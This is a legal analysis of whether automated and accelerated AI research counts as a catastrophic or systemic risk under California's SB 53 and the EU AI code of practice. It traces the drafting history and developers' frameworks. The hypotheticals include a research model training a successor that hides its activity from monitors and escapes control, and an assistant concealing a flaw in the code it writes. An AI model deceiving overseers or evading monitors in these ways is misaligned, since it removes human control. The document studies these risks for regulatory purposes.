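SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute" either. The nearest established standard is the "substantial factor" test, which California courts use to decide whether conduct caused an injury. The state's Supreme Court described it in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, as a relatively broad standard under which a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical". Under CACI No. 430, the state's standard jury instruction on the test, a factor must be more than "remote or trivial" but need not be the only cause. Courts use the test to decide liability after an injury, whereas SB 53 uses "materially contribute" to define a risk in advance. A court interpreting SB 53 might borrow the test but wouldn't have to.

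By that standard, A's contribution looks ample, since A designed most of B's training. The human approvals along the way don't help the company much, because its own staff gave them. The definition concerns what the developer's use of a model contributes, and that use includes what the staff decide to do with the model's work.

However, showing that automated AI research contributed to a disaster doesn't necessarily show that acceleration did. Investigators might, for example, trace the disaster to one of A's reward rules, which happened to teach B to hide its activity from monitors. That rule would have done the same damage if A had taken ten years to write it.

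To show that acceleration contributed, they would have to trace some of the harm to B arriving a year early. This is difficult because, under the jury instruction, conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The company could argue that its human researchers would have built B a year later anyway, and that B would have escaped then.

This defence is weaker than it sounds. A poisoner can't excuse himself by pointing out that his victim would have died eventually, and damage this year is arguably a different harm from damage next year. Still, the two sides would probably argue about what the extra year would have changed. If the company had planned to install better monitoring in those months, or a software supplier was about to fix the flaw that B exploited, losing the year removed a chance to prevent the disaster. If B would have escaped just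 as easily a year later, acceleration may have changed only the date of the disaster.

The two-model reading therefore works better for automation than for acceleration. An automated researcher that designs a dangerous successor contributes to whatever the successor does, but a faster pace contributes only if someone would have made good use of the lost time.

### Whether the closed list rules the argument out

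A lawyer for the developer might rely instead on the maxim that when a legislature lists specific things, it implicitly excludes everything else. AI research isn't on the definition's list, so perhaps the Legislature meant to exclude disasters that come about through it.

This misapplies the list, which covers what a model has to do in the incident. A separate phrase covers the developer's contribution, and it includes "use" without limiting its purpose. A law about machinery that causes fires would cover a shoemaking machine that caused one, even if it never mentioned shoemaking. Research can likewise be the use that contributes to a disaster, even though it can't be the listed conduct.

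### What the clauses on internal use add

Four provisions of section 22757.12 bear on models like A, which a company uses only in-house. Under (a)(2), the company must set capability thresholds. Under (a)(4), its framework must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Under (a)(10), it must manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of its models, including risk from a model that circumvents oversight. Under (d), it must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

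These clauses give the two-model reading some support. AI research is one of the main uses a company would have for a frontier model internally, and "resulting from" is broad enough to include harm caused through a successor model. The threshold clause is broader still because it covers capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, rather than the risk itself. A company can therefore sensibly set a threshold for skill at AI research, as some developers have.

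None of these provisions can widen the definition. Those in (a)(2), (a)(10) and (d) use the defined term. The one in (a)(4) doesn't, but it sets out part of what a framework must contain, and SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for dealing with catastrophic risks. With the full definition substituted for "catastrophic risk", (a)(10) creates a duty to manage foreseeable and material risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, from a single incident of the listed kind, that result from internal use. The words about internal use only limit which catastrophic risks the duty covers. The reference to circumventing oversight doesn't add other risks, because it follows "including" and so gives an example of a catastrophic risk from internal use. A model that evades its monitors with no prospect of doing serious damage is not such an example. If A reaches a company's threshold for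 research skill, the company then has to ask whether A poses a catastrophic risk, and the answer can be no.

The choice between the one-model and two-model readings matters most under (a)(4). Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 leaves "extensively" undefined, but a model that does research for the whole company surely qualifies. When the company is deciding whether to use A this way, the one-model reading requires it to consider only what A might do, while the two-model reading also requires it to consider what A will help build. Once B exists, the two readings give nearly the same result, because the definition covers developing B, and the company has to assess B no matter who or what designed it. The two-model reading mostly makes the company think about B earlier, which is useful when the pace of research has doubled.

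The reporting duty in (d) puts little pressure on a company that prefers not to do so. Cal OES's web page for these filings, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, calls for summaries of "any assessments", and a company that has not assessed a route from A to a later disaster has no such assessment to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn more generally that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. That reason is stronger when the definition is open to argument.

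Some advisers to California now want rules aimed directly at automated AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, says the state will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. In November 2026 a panel that Newsom convened recommended letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is weak evidence about what the present definition covers, because SB 53 gives the state no power to limit research of any kind.

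The panel also recommended making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This is stronger evidence that current reports are incomplete, since a state that already received full accounts of automated research would have less need to ask. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that at the start of December lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations but had not passed them. Until they do, the developer in the no-harm case can leave its computing figure and the doubled speed of its research out of its summaries to the state, unless it concludes that the speed could contribute to a disaster on the list.

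## How the EU code treats automated AI research

The European code, unlike SB 53, mentions automated AI research by name. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk, meaning a factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or with other factors. Earlier drafts listed it as a systemic risk itself. A company that has signed the code therefore has to consider how good its model is at AI research. In the no-harm case, the company doesn't have to treat the doubled pace as a risk, and it couldn't easily do so without naming some harm that the pace might lead to. But the code and the EU AI Act allow for many more kinds of harm than SB 53 does, including some that involve no deaths, no property damage and no single incident.

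### From lists to identified risks

Appendix 1.1 of the code lists five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that companies must draw on, including major accidents, threats to economic security and "concentration of power".

Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it. Six further characteristics, such as "high velocity", count in favour of treating a risk as systemic but are not required.

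Appendix 1.3 lists the sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies of a model, such as acting against what people intended) and 13 other factors, such as the level of human oversight. Automating AI research is the eleventh capability. The tenth is the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". A model self-improves by changing itself, but it can automate AI research by building an entirely different model. A company can therefore apply the eleventh entry without deciding whether its next model is new or an improved version of the old one.

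The four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4 are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The list does not include automated AI research.

Under Measure 2.1, every signatory uses these lists to identify the risks it must analyse. It must identify the four specified risks. It must also list risks that could stem from its model, based on the five types, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. Under Measure 2.2, it develops scenarios in which each identified risk might materialise. If it finds a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from developing or using the model, as well as releasing it, until it has dealt with the problem.

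The company considers a source only while working out where a risk could come from and how likely that risk is.

### The no-harm case under loss of control

Because loss of control is a specified systemic risk, the developer in the no-harm case has to analyse it even if it looks very unlikely. Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. The code lists several possible causes, including deception, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A model that does AI research for its developer could clearly fit the last of these.

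The company might write a scenario in which the research model trains a successor that behaves well in tests and then hides its activity from monitors. To estimate how likely this is, the company would have to find out how much of the training the research model can design alone, and whether the staff who approve each run would notice a problem. It could do this without measuring the pace of its research.

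The specified risk is that humans lose control, and the pace of research matters if it weakens that control. Suppose ten staff can properly check 200 experiments a week. If the model starts running 400 and no staff are added, each experiment gets half the attention and the staff are more likely to miss something. A company that doubled its checking along with its research could honestly report that the speed had added very little to the risk. Speed is also only one possible cause of losing control. A company whose research had not sped up at all might have a serious problem because its model resisted attempts to shut it down.

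This definition largely avoids the dispute about two models that arises under SB 53. The company assesses risks stemming from its research model, but the definition refers to humans losing control of "a model", which need not be the research model, and expressly mentions creating other models. The research model can therefore pose the risk even if humans lose control of its successor instead.

The successor would probably count as a "model" under the code even if the company trained it with very little computing power, which might take it outside SB 53. The code normally uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but computing power is not the only test for systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage of the Act under which a model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the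 most advanced models. A successor worth worrying about would probably have them.

### Assistance that falls short of automation

People still direct the research in the no-harm case, so the company could argue that its model assists research rather than automating it. The code does not define "automate". In ordinary usage, automating part of a job counts as automation, as when a factory automates its packing but people still drive the vans. But one could also read the phrase as covering only a model that can do the whole job.

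The broader reading is better because the entry concerns what a model can do, whereas the humans in the no-harm case are part of how the company uses it. Appendix 3 requires companies to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, which might show that the model could do much more alone than its developer allows. Appendix 1.3 also lists the level of human oversight as a separate source of risk. There would be less reason to do so if the research entry applied only to models that work without people, though this argument is weaker because the list has plenty of other overlaps.

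On the broader reading, almost any frontier model would have the capability to some degree, because almost any can write some of the code for an AI experiment. Similar breadth counted against the two-model reading of SB 53, because it would have turned most improvements into catastrophic risks. Breadth is less of a problem under the code because companies only have to examine a source of risk in connection with some risk, and recital (c) allows them to adjust the depth of their scrutiny to the size of the risk.

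Even if a court or regulator adopted the narrow reading, the company could not safely ignore research assistance. The list of sources is explicitly not exhaustive, and the definition of a source includes anything that might give rise to systemic risk in combination with other factors. An assistant that doubles the pace of research while its developer's safety checks stay the same could easily meet that definition.

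The word "autonomously" in the description of loss of control is a greater obstacle to coverage, since a model that needs approval for each step is not creating other models autonomously. However, the same sentence lists other ways the risk "may emerge", including deception. An AI research assistant that hides a flaw in the code it writes might cause a loss of control this way, even if a person approves every step.

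### Acceleration as a systemic risk of its own

Acceleration itself can become an identified risk only through the open route in Measure 2.1. The no-harm case has only some of the characteristics in Appendix 1.2.

| Characteristic of the risk | Does acceleration have it in the no-harm case? |
|---|---|
| Essential: specific to the most advanced capabilities | Probably, since weaker models have not doubled the pace of research |
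| Essential: significant impact on the EU market | Not by itself; it depends on what the faster research leads to |
| Essential: impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Arguable, and only through later models, because no outsider uses this one |
| Contributing: increases with capability | Yes |
| Contributing: increases with reach | No, because the model has no outside users |
| Contributing: can materialise rapidly and outpace mitigations | Yes, if safeguards do not speed up as well |
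| Contributing: can trigger other systemic risks | Yes, by bringing forward models that are good at hacking or weapons design |
| Contributing: difficult or impossible to reverse | Partly; the company can slow down, but it can't undo its discoveries |
| Contributing: a few actors can have a disproportionate impact | Yes, since one company is enough |

Acceleration fits the contributing characteristics well. It is hard to think of a better example of something that can set off other systemic risks. But all nine characteristics, essential and contributing, describe a risk, so they help only once the company has identified one, and contributing characteristics can't make up for a missing essential one.

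The Act's definitions explain what is missing. Article 3(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk by combining how likely a harm is to occur with how severe it would be. Under the code's glossary, this definition prevails over any competing interpretation of "risk". The Commission's explanation of the rules, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), similarly describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm".

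A company that tried to treat acceleration as a risk would have trouble with this definition under Measure 3.4, which requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code suggests formats such as a table of probability against impact. The company could enter a probability of 100%, since it knows that its research has sped up, but if the acceleration caused no harm, it would have no severity to enter. To complete the table, it would have to name something that the acceleration might lead to, such as a wave of cyberattacks that banks had no time to prepare for. It would then be estimating the risk of the attacks, with acceleration as one of their sources.

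### Market impact without harm

Article 3(65) of the Act, which Appendix 1 of the code quotes, might offer a way around this. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' "reach" or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Only the second condition mentions negative effects, so if a company's faster research transformed the European software market, a lawyer could argue that the impact was significant and that nobody needed to show harm.

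This argument probably fails. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as "a risk", and the definition of risk already includes harm. Harm is central to that definition, so it would be odd if Article 3(65) dropped it without explanation.

The model in the no-harm case also has no reach in any ordinary sense, since only the developer's staff can use it. The code's list of sources includes the number of business users and end-users, which suggests that reach depends mostly on how many people use a model. The company's later products may have millions of users, but those users count towards the reach of the products, not of the research model. If the company sold the research model to every other AI developer and the whole industry doubled its pace, the model would have reach, but there would still be no harm.

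### Harms that SB 53 leaves out

The Act does not limit harm to injury and property damage, so under the open route a signatory has to consider at least three kinds of harm that would not count under SB 53.

Concentration of power is the most promising candidate. If the company's research ran at twice its rivals' pace and each model helped to build the next, after a few years it might have systems that no competitor or government could match. Ministries and businesses might depend on those systems for things they could no longer do themselves. This could damage democratic government even if there were no accidents and every model remained under human control. But if all the leading companies doubled their pace together, power might be no more concentrated than before. A company assessing this risk would therefore need to know its rivals' pace as well as its own.

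The code does not define economic security, which could refer to people's livelihoods or to a country's ability to withstand a shock. Under either meaning, speed can be part of the harm. If AI replaces a million jobs over twenty years, many of the workers will retire or retrain. The same losses over two years would be much worse. In the escaped model example discussed under SB 53, by contrast, the company could argue that acceleration had changed only the date of the disaster.

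Risks to society as a whole are the broadest and vaguest type. A company could argue that halving the time hospitals, schools and regulators have to prepare for each new model harms society. This is true only if somebody would have used the extra time and suffers without it. If having less time were a harm in itself, every fast-moving technology would count as a risk to society.

In all three examples, the identified risk would be concentrated power, economic insecurity or unprepared institutions, and automated research would be its source. The code does not forbid a company from calling the risk "acceleration" in its own documents, but the company would still have to describe one of these harms in its scenarios.

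The company also has considerable discretion over the result. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1 when it compiles its list, so it can't leave out concentration of power just because the subject is awkward. But after the analysis, the company decides whether the risk is systemic. It has a reason to decide that it isn't, because each additional systemic risk means more scenarios, testing and limits. As a partial check, Measure 7.3 requires the company to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, describing how the company identified risks beyond the specified four.

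### Recital 110 and "training other models"

One phrase in the Act itself comes close to naming automated AI research. *Recital 110* lists risks that international approaches have identified as needing attention, including those from models copying themselves or "training other models". The model in the no-harm case does the latter when it helps train its successors.

The phrase shows that the EU's legislators had models training other models in mind, and it is hard to reconcile with any claim that building AI models is outside the subject of systemic risk. It doesn't show that they considered this training a harm, because the wording "risks from" makes it a cause of risk. The same sentence mixes dangers with the abilities that produce them. It also lists "offensive cyber capabilities" and a model's capacity to control physical systems, neither of which is a harm. The recital doesn't mention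 pace either, so it would also cover a model that took ten years to train another.

A recital also has limited legal force. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice under which a recital may "cast light on" how to interpret a rule, and a series of cases for the principle that a recital cannot override the provisions themselves. Recital 110 can therefore help show that automated research is relevant to systemic risk, but it can't remove the requirement of harm in Article 3(2).

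### Purpose and precaution

Recital (i) of the code sets out how to interpret it, and partly supports each side. It calls for a purposive reading, focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, because AI is developing rapidly and the code has to stay "effective, relevant, and future-proof". It would be strange to treat what is making AI develop faster as irrelevant to a code with that aim.

However, the recital is more specific about Appendix 1. In cases of doubt, signatories should interpret it in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm, together with the Act's definition of systemic risk. A signatory unsure whether acceleration belongs on a list of risks should therefore consider the harm it could cause. The reference to good faith would also make it difficult for a company to claim that concentrated power is harmless because nobody has been injured.

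Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, is more helpful to those who want companies to take acceleration seriously. Under this recital, because the science may not yet permit a complete assessment of some risks, companies should take into account the extrapolation of models' "research and development trajectories" when they identify systemic risks. A measured doubling in the pace of research is important evidence about such a trajectory. If a model can't yet help anyone attack a power grid, but its successors will probably be able to within six months at the new pace, the company should consider that danger now.

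Precaution lets a company identify a risk on less evidence, but the risk must still involve a harm. The recital treats the trajectory as information about risks, not as a harm in itself.

### Where the code makes speed matter

The doubled pace has more definite consequences for the company's other risk assessments. For most identified risks, including all four specified ones, a signatory defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. Measure 1.1 requires it to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

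Suppose the company in the no-harm case had expected to reach its next tier for cyber offence in 18 months. If progress towards that tier doubles in pace, the estimate should fall to nine months. Measure 1.3 requires the company to keep this part of its framework up to date, so it would have to revise the estimate because of acceleration alone, even if there had been no accident and it did not classify acceleration as a risk. The code weakens this requirement by allowing companies to give estimates as ranges. A company that had written "one to three years" might say that its range needed only a small adjustment.

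These estimates have received some official attention. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that forecasting was a key topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where companies discuss the code with the Commission.

Companies must carry out lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and they may define these points by time, computing power or stage of development. If a company tests every three months and its research doubles in pace, its models will change about twice as much between tests. The company could avoid this by tying its tests to measured capability. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after an assessment, and faster improvements will use up the same margin sooner.

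Finally, a company must reassess its framework if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The code gives the example of a material change in how the company develops its models that could foreseeably make a systemic risk unacceptable. Handing much of the research to AI is clearly a material change, but the example again covers it only if it could foreseeably raise some systemic risk to an unacceptable level.

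### What companies report about models that build models

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, and two provisions on the report deal directly with AI research. Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes how the model has been used and is expected to be used, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under Measure 7.3, it outlines its plans for developing the model further in the following six months, including any use of "other AI models and/or AI systems" to do so. It must also describe how future models may differ from current ones.

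If a company uses the same model for its own research and for its customers, Measure 7.1 requires it to report the research use. The model in the no-harm case never reaches customers, so it may never have a Model Report. But it would probably appear in the reports on the company's released models, because it is one of the "other AI models" that the company will use to improve them. The AI Office could learn from those reports that the model exists and roughly what it does.

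The AI Office might not learn how much faster the research has become, because neither provision requires the company to state the pace of its research, the share of work that AI performs or the computing power involved. Measure 7.5 comes closest. It requires the report to contain information that helps the AI Office understand whether a model's development or use has materially changed "the systemic risk landscape". The code's examples are technical, such as a new architecture that makes models much more efficient or reasoning that humans find harder to read. These are only examples, and a doubling in the pace of research would seem at least as important as any of them. Still, a company could reply that it has reported each discovery and that making discoveries faster is not a separate change.

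### Models that never leave the company

It is unsettled whether the Act covers the model in the no-harm case at all. Pistillo calls the application of the Act to internal models "an open question", though he finds more arguments for coverage than against. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market", which doesn't sound like internal use. His more persuasive argument for coverage relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Research models usually need tools and computing access, so developers generally build them into systems. But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts scientific research. Pistillo reads this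 exemption as covering only systems built and used solely for research that isn't aimed at products, so a model used to improve its developer's next product would probably fall outside it. He admits that the boundary is blurry, and it is unclear how the Act's references to use "in the Union" apply to a company whose researchers all work elsewhere. If his reading of recital 97 is right, the developer in the no-harm case would arguably have to give the AI Office a Model Report before its staff started using the model.

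### Guidance since the code's publication

The AI Office can influence how signatories answer many of these questions without rewriting the code. Recital (i) requires them to interpret the code together with the office's guidance on the Act, and Measure 2.1 requires them to consider relevant information from the office when they list possible risks. If the office told signatories that automated research might concentrate power or shorten the time for testing, they would have to consider this, but they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

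The Signatory Taskforce discussed a related subject, "marginal-risk" clauses, at its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Companies put these clauses in their frameworks for situations where they may want to advance a model's capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office emphasised that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's summary does not mention automated AI research.

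In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the text on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Automated AI research would meet that condition more easily than most entries on their list of sources. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027. By then, a company that had doubled its research pace in late 2026 would have done well over a year's worth of research at the old rate after the change.

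## How automated AI research moved from the EU code's list of risks to its list of sources

The experts who drafted the EU code at first classed automated AI research as a systemic risk in its own right, citing concern about the pace of progress. In the next draft they made it part of another risk, loss of control, and over the following two versions they removed the wording about pace. They never explained this change. The original classification shows that the drafters once thought acceleration could fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, but it helps only modestly in interpreting the final text.

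| Version | Automated AI research among the risks | Does that wording mention pace? | Also a listed source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | An entry of its own | Yes | No |
| Second draft, December 2024 | An example under "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Part of "loss of control" | No | Yes |
| Final text, July 2025 | A possible cause of loss of control, in different words | No | Yes |

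### The entry in the first draft

On 14 November 2024, the European Commission published *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and the other chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups. The draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development". It explained the last in one sentence: "This could greatly increase the pace of AI development, potentially leading to unpredictable developments" of models with systemic risk. The sentence does not mention injuries, attacks or models escaping control.

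Signatories were to treat all six types as systemic risks. The developer in the no-harm case would therefore have had to start by treating its doubled pace as a systemic risk, unless it could argue that research directed by people was not "automated use". It would then have had to analyse how its model could create the risk and how likely that was, and sort the relevant capabilities into tiers of severity, including one that was intolerable without safeguards.

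The drafters seem to have listed the entry as a risk on purpose. They already had a separate list of dangerous capabilities that might cause systemic risk, and it included the "ability to train other models". They apparently saw that ability as a source of risk, and the use of models to speed up research as a risk. They also listed several ways in which a risk might unfold, and one of them, "recursive (feedback loops)", is a good description of models helping to build better models.

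But the drafters chose the six types of risk before deciding what makes a risk systemic. Directly below the list, they asked readers which criteria to use. They also told signatories to interpret the list, when in doubt, in light of the Act's definition of risk, which requires a harm. Their sentence about AI research did not name a harm, since an unpredictable development can be beneficial. So finding a harm in acceleration itself was difficult from the start.

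Some readers found the entry strange, but the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reproduced all six types in a summary of the draft for clients and called them "largely self-explanatory".

### Criticism of the list

Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disagreed. Its *EU AI Act* (12 December 2024), which summarises its comments on the first draft, argues that the item on AI research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at best be a risk factor for other risks.

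This was part of Hugging Face's broader complaint that the list favoured remote dangers which a few large developers had already chosen to work on, and that smaller developers would struggle to deal with categories with so little evidence behind them. It wanted more attention to failures of AI that businesses deploy in critical settings, such as faulty AI-written code causing an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's. It dismissed loss of control as "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model".

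Parts of Hugging Face's argument are less convincing since the breach of its own systems and METR's findings on acceleration at Anthropic. But it objected to the AI research entry because the entry classified a risk factor as a risk, and that objection holds however likely or large the acceleration is. The objection is strong because it matches the Act's definition of risk.

The drafters' next version partly matched Hugging Face's position, but this is poor evidence that the company persuaded them. They received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft, and some other respondents may well have defended the entry. They also kept loss of control, which Hugging Face had criticised more harshly, and moved AI research into it.

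Other critics thought the drafters were giving up too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the safeguards in a later draft were "considerably diluted" from the first and that the range of risks had narrowed. The institute was criticising the code as a whole, not specifically defending the entry on AI research.

### The second draft

In December 2024, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cut the list from six types of risk to five by dropping the entry for automated AI research. It also renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and gave it a much longer description, which covered the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI that might threaten public safety or cause other systemic risks.

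The drafters' examples of this included "automated AI research and development" capabilities "that could greatly accelerate AI research and development, potentially leading to unpredictable developments" of models. This explanation comes from the first draft, with small changes, so the drafters kept the concern about pace even though they removed the separate entry.

Automated AI research did not fit well in the list of sources. In the no-harm case, people can still oversee and control the model, so the developer could say that the description did not apply, even though the model plainly had one of the capabilities that the description was supposed to include. The drafters may have assumed that faster research makes models harder to oversee, which is plausible, but they didn't explain the connection.

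The same draft made two other changes relevant to acceleration. It added automated AI research to the list of capabilities that companies must consider as sources of risk, as a separate item from self-improvement and the ability to train other models. It also added the precautionary paragraph on research trajectories that survives in the final code as part of recital (g). This second addition suggests that the drafters had not dismissed the speed of progress as irrelevant.

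### The third draft and the final text

In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the concern about pace and returned to the name "loss of control", because stakeholders had said it was clearer. The entry still covered AI research, but now referred to models "conducting autonomous AI research and development". The stated concern was that this could lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of new models "without adequate risk mitigations".

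This changed which companies the wording described. Under the second draft, a company whose researchers directed a very fast AI assistant would have struggled to show that the example did not cover it. Under the third draft, it could say that its research was not autonomous and that its safeguards had kept up. A company whose AI systems did research alone, slowly and without proper safeguards, would have fitted the new wording much better.

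In the final version of July 2025, Samwald and colleagues defined loss of control by what humans lose, and listed models creating or improving other models as one of several possible sources of that loss. The two preceding drafts had "included" certain capabilities in the risk itself, but the final text treats them as causes. The phrase "AI research and development" remains only in the list of sources.

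The final text gives a company that wants to avoid assessing acceleration more room to argue than the first draft would have. The legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis was worried about such arguments in general. According to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Chair AI Regulation's summary of his 2025 paper, he finds the Act's definition of systemic risk ambiguous, partly because it uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact" without making clear how they differ. The definition can be read in two ways, which differ over where a risk must come from and how far it must affect the EU market. The summary warns that a company might concede that a risk was serious but deny that it was systemic, or deny that it fitted any category in the code.

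The first draft's separate entry for automated AI research would have ruled out both arguments, because signatories would have had to treat such research as a systemic risk whatever they thought of the Act's definition. Under the final text, a company can try either argument, but it would still have to include research ability in its analysis of loss of control.

### The reasons the drafters gave

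The drafters explained their changes in notes attached to the second and third drafts, but those notes include no reason for moving automated AI research. The closest is a general remark in the second draft that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", although companies should consider them when analysing risk. That remark is consistent with the move and resembles Hugging Face's objection, but the drafters did not connect it to AI research.

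The remark would be an incomplete explanation anyway. The drafters kept cyber offence on the list of risks, describing it as risks related to "offensive cyber capabilities" that could enable large-scale attacks. They could have written a similar entry about research capabilities, but it would have had to say what those capabilities could enable. Their best attempt had been "unpredictable developments", which is much vaguer than large-scale attacks.

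The second draft also lists the considerations the drafters had used to choose the remaining risks. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of a risk, such as whether the "resulting harm" could appear quickly or be hard to reverse. Others were practical, such as whether major international reports recognised the risk and whether a developer could assess it. The drafters did not publish how they had judged automated AI research against any of these considerations, so the list doesn't explain why they removed it from the list of risks.

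According to the notes to the third draft, some risks were removed from the list because other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt with them better. That plausibly explains the removal of illegal discrimination in that draft. It does not explain the removal of automated AI research, which had already lost its entry three months earlier and is hardly addressed by data protection and online platform laws. On loss of control, the notes explain why the old name returned but not why the words about pace were removed.

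### Whether the drafters rejected acceleration or absorbed it

A lawyer for the developer in the no-harm case could argue that the drafters rejected acceleration as a risk. They had a sentence that covered the case almost exactly, and they removed it after considering it for several months. On this view, nobody should read the final code as if it still contained that sentence.

This is good evidence against a claim that every signatory must treat acceleration as a systemic risk, but much weaker evidence that acceleration can never be one. The entry was removed from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess, and something can be a systemic risk without being on that list. Under all three drafts, companies could identify further systemic risks themselves. The drafters also warned in each preamble, including that of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that the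 absence of specific measures did not absolve companies of responsibility for systemic risks. In a statement on the final chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters say the "core component" of the Act's definition is that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Automated AI research easily meets that condition, so the drafters probably did not remove the entry for failing to meet it.

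A regulator who wanted to cover acceleration could argue instead that the drafters absorbed it into loss of control. The second draft is good evidence for this, because it repeats the old explanation nearly word for word. The argument would probably be right if that draft had been final. But the drafters rewrote the entry twice more, each time moving it further from the pace of research. A regulator can still argue that fast research weakens human control at a particular company, but the drafting history adds little to that argument.

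Neither account fits the whole history. The drafters made automation part of loss of control, where it remains, described as models creating or improving other models. They kept acceleration alongside it for one draft, then dropped it without saying whether they had rejected it, thought it was covered elsewhere or preferred shorter wording.

### How much weight the drafts carry

The experts, whom the AI Office had chosen partly for their independence, began work on the code in October 2024, when the AI Act was already in force. Their drafts therefore show how they understood "systemic risk", not what the legislators meant by it, so they aren't the kind of drafting history that the EU's Court of Justice sometimes uses to interpret a law. All nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the final Safety and Security chapter had also worked on the first draft, so the arrival of new people with different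 views can't explain the change.

The drafters also described the second draft as a "work-in-progress" and said they might not yet have got to the parts that had not changed. Wording that lasted one or two drafts may therefore not reflect a firm view.

The drafters' final choice of list carries more weight. In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act calls for the code to identify the types of systemic risk and, where appropriate, their sources. By listing automated AI research as a source, the drafters were making a classification the Act provides for. But in the same note, the AI Office said that the meaning of systemic risk must be uniform for all providers, including those who never sign the code, and suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The drafters kept the list in the code. Any guidance the AI Office published on whether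 a faster pace of research can be a systemic risk would count for far more than a sentence the drafters deleted in 2025.

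## How developers classify research acceleration

SB 53 and the EU code both let developers set their own capability thresholds, so companies make the first decision on whether research acceleration is a legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic treat a model's ability to do AI research as a serious danger in their voluntary policies, but neither lists it as a separate risk category in its published documents on legal compliance. This omission is consistent with the view that acceleration matters legally only because it could lead to some other harm. It is weak evidence, though, because a company may keep a promise out of a legal document for reasons unrelated to what the law means.

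### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the framework that the European code requires. The company also has an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

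Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could create new risks of severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI Self-improvement". OpenAI says self-improvement could create new challenges for human control. One of the company thresholds that Pistillo quotes matches this category and refers to a system's ability "to accelerate AI research", including by increasing its own capability. The no-harm case fits that wording well, since a model can accelerate research without replacing the people who direct it. According to a comparison of company policies by the software vendor Future AGI, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and safeguards during development for one that reaches "Critical". Only the Critical rule clearly affects a model that the company never releases.

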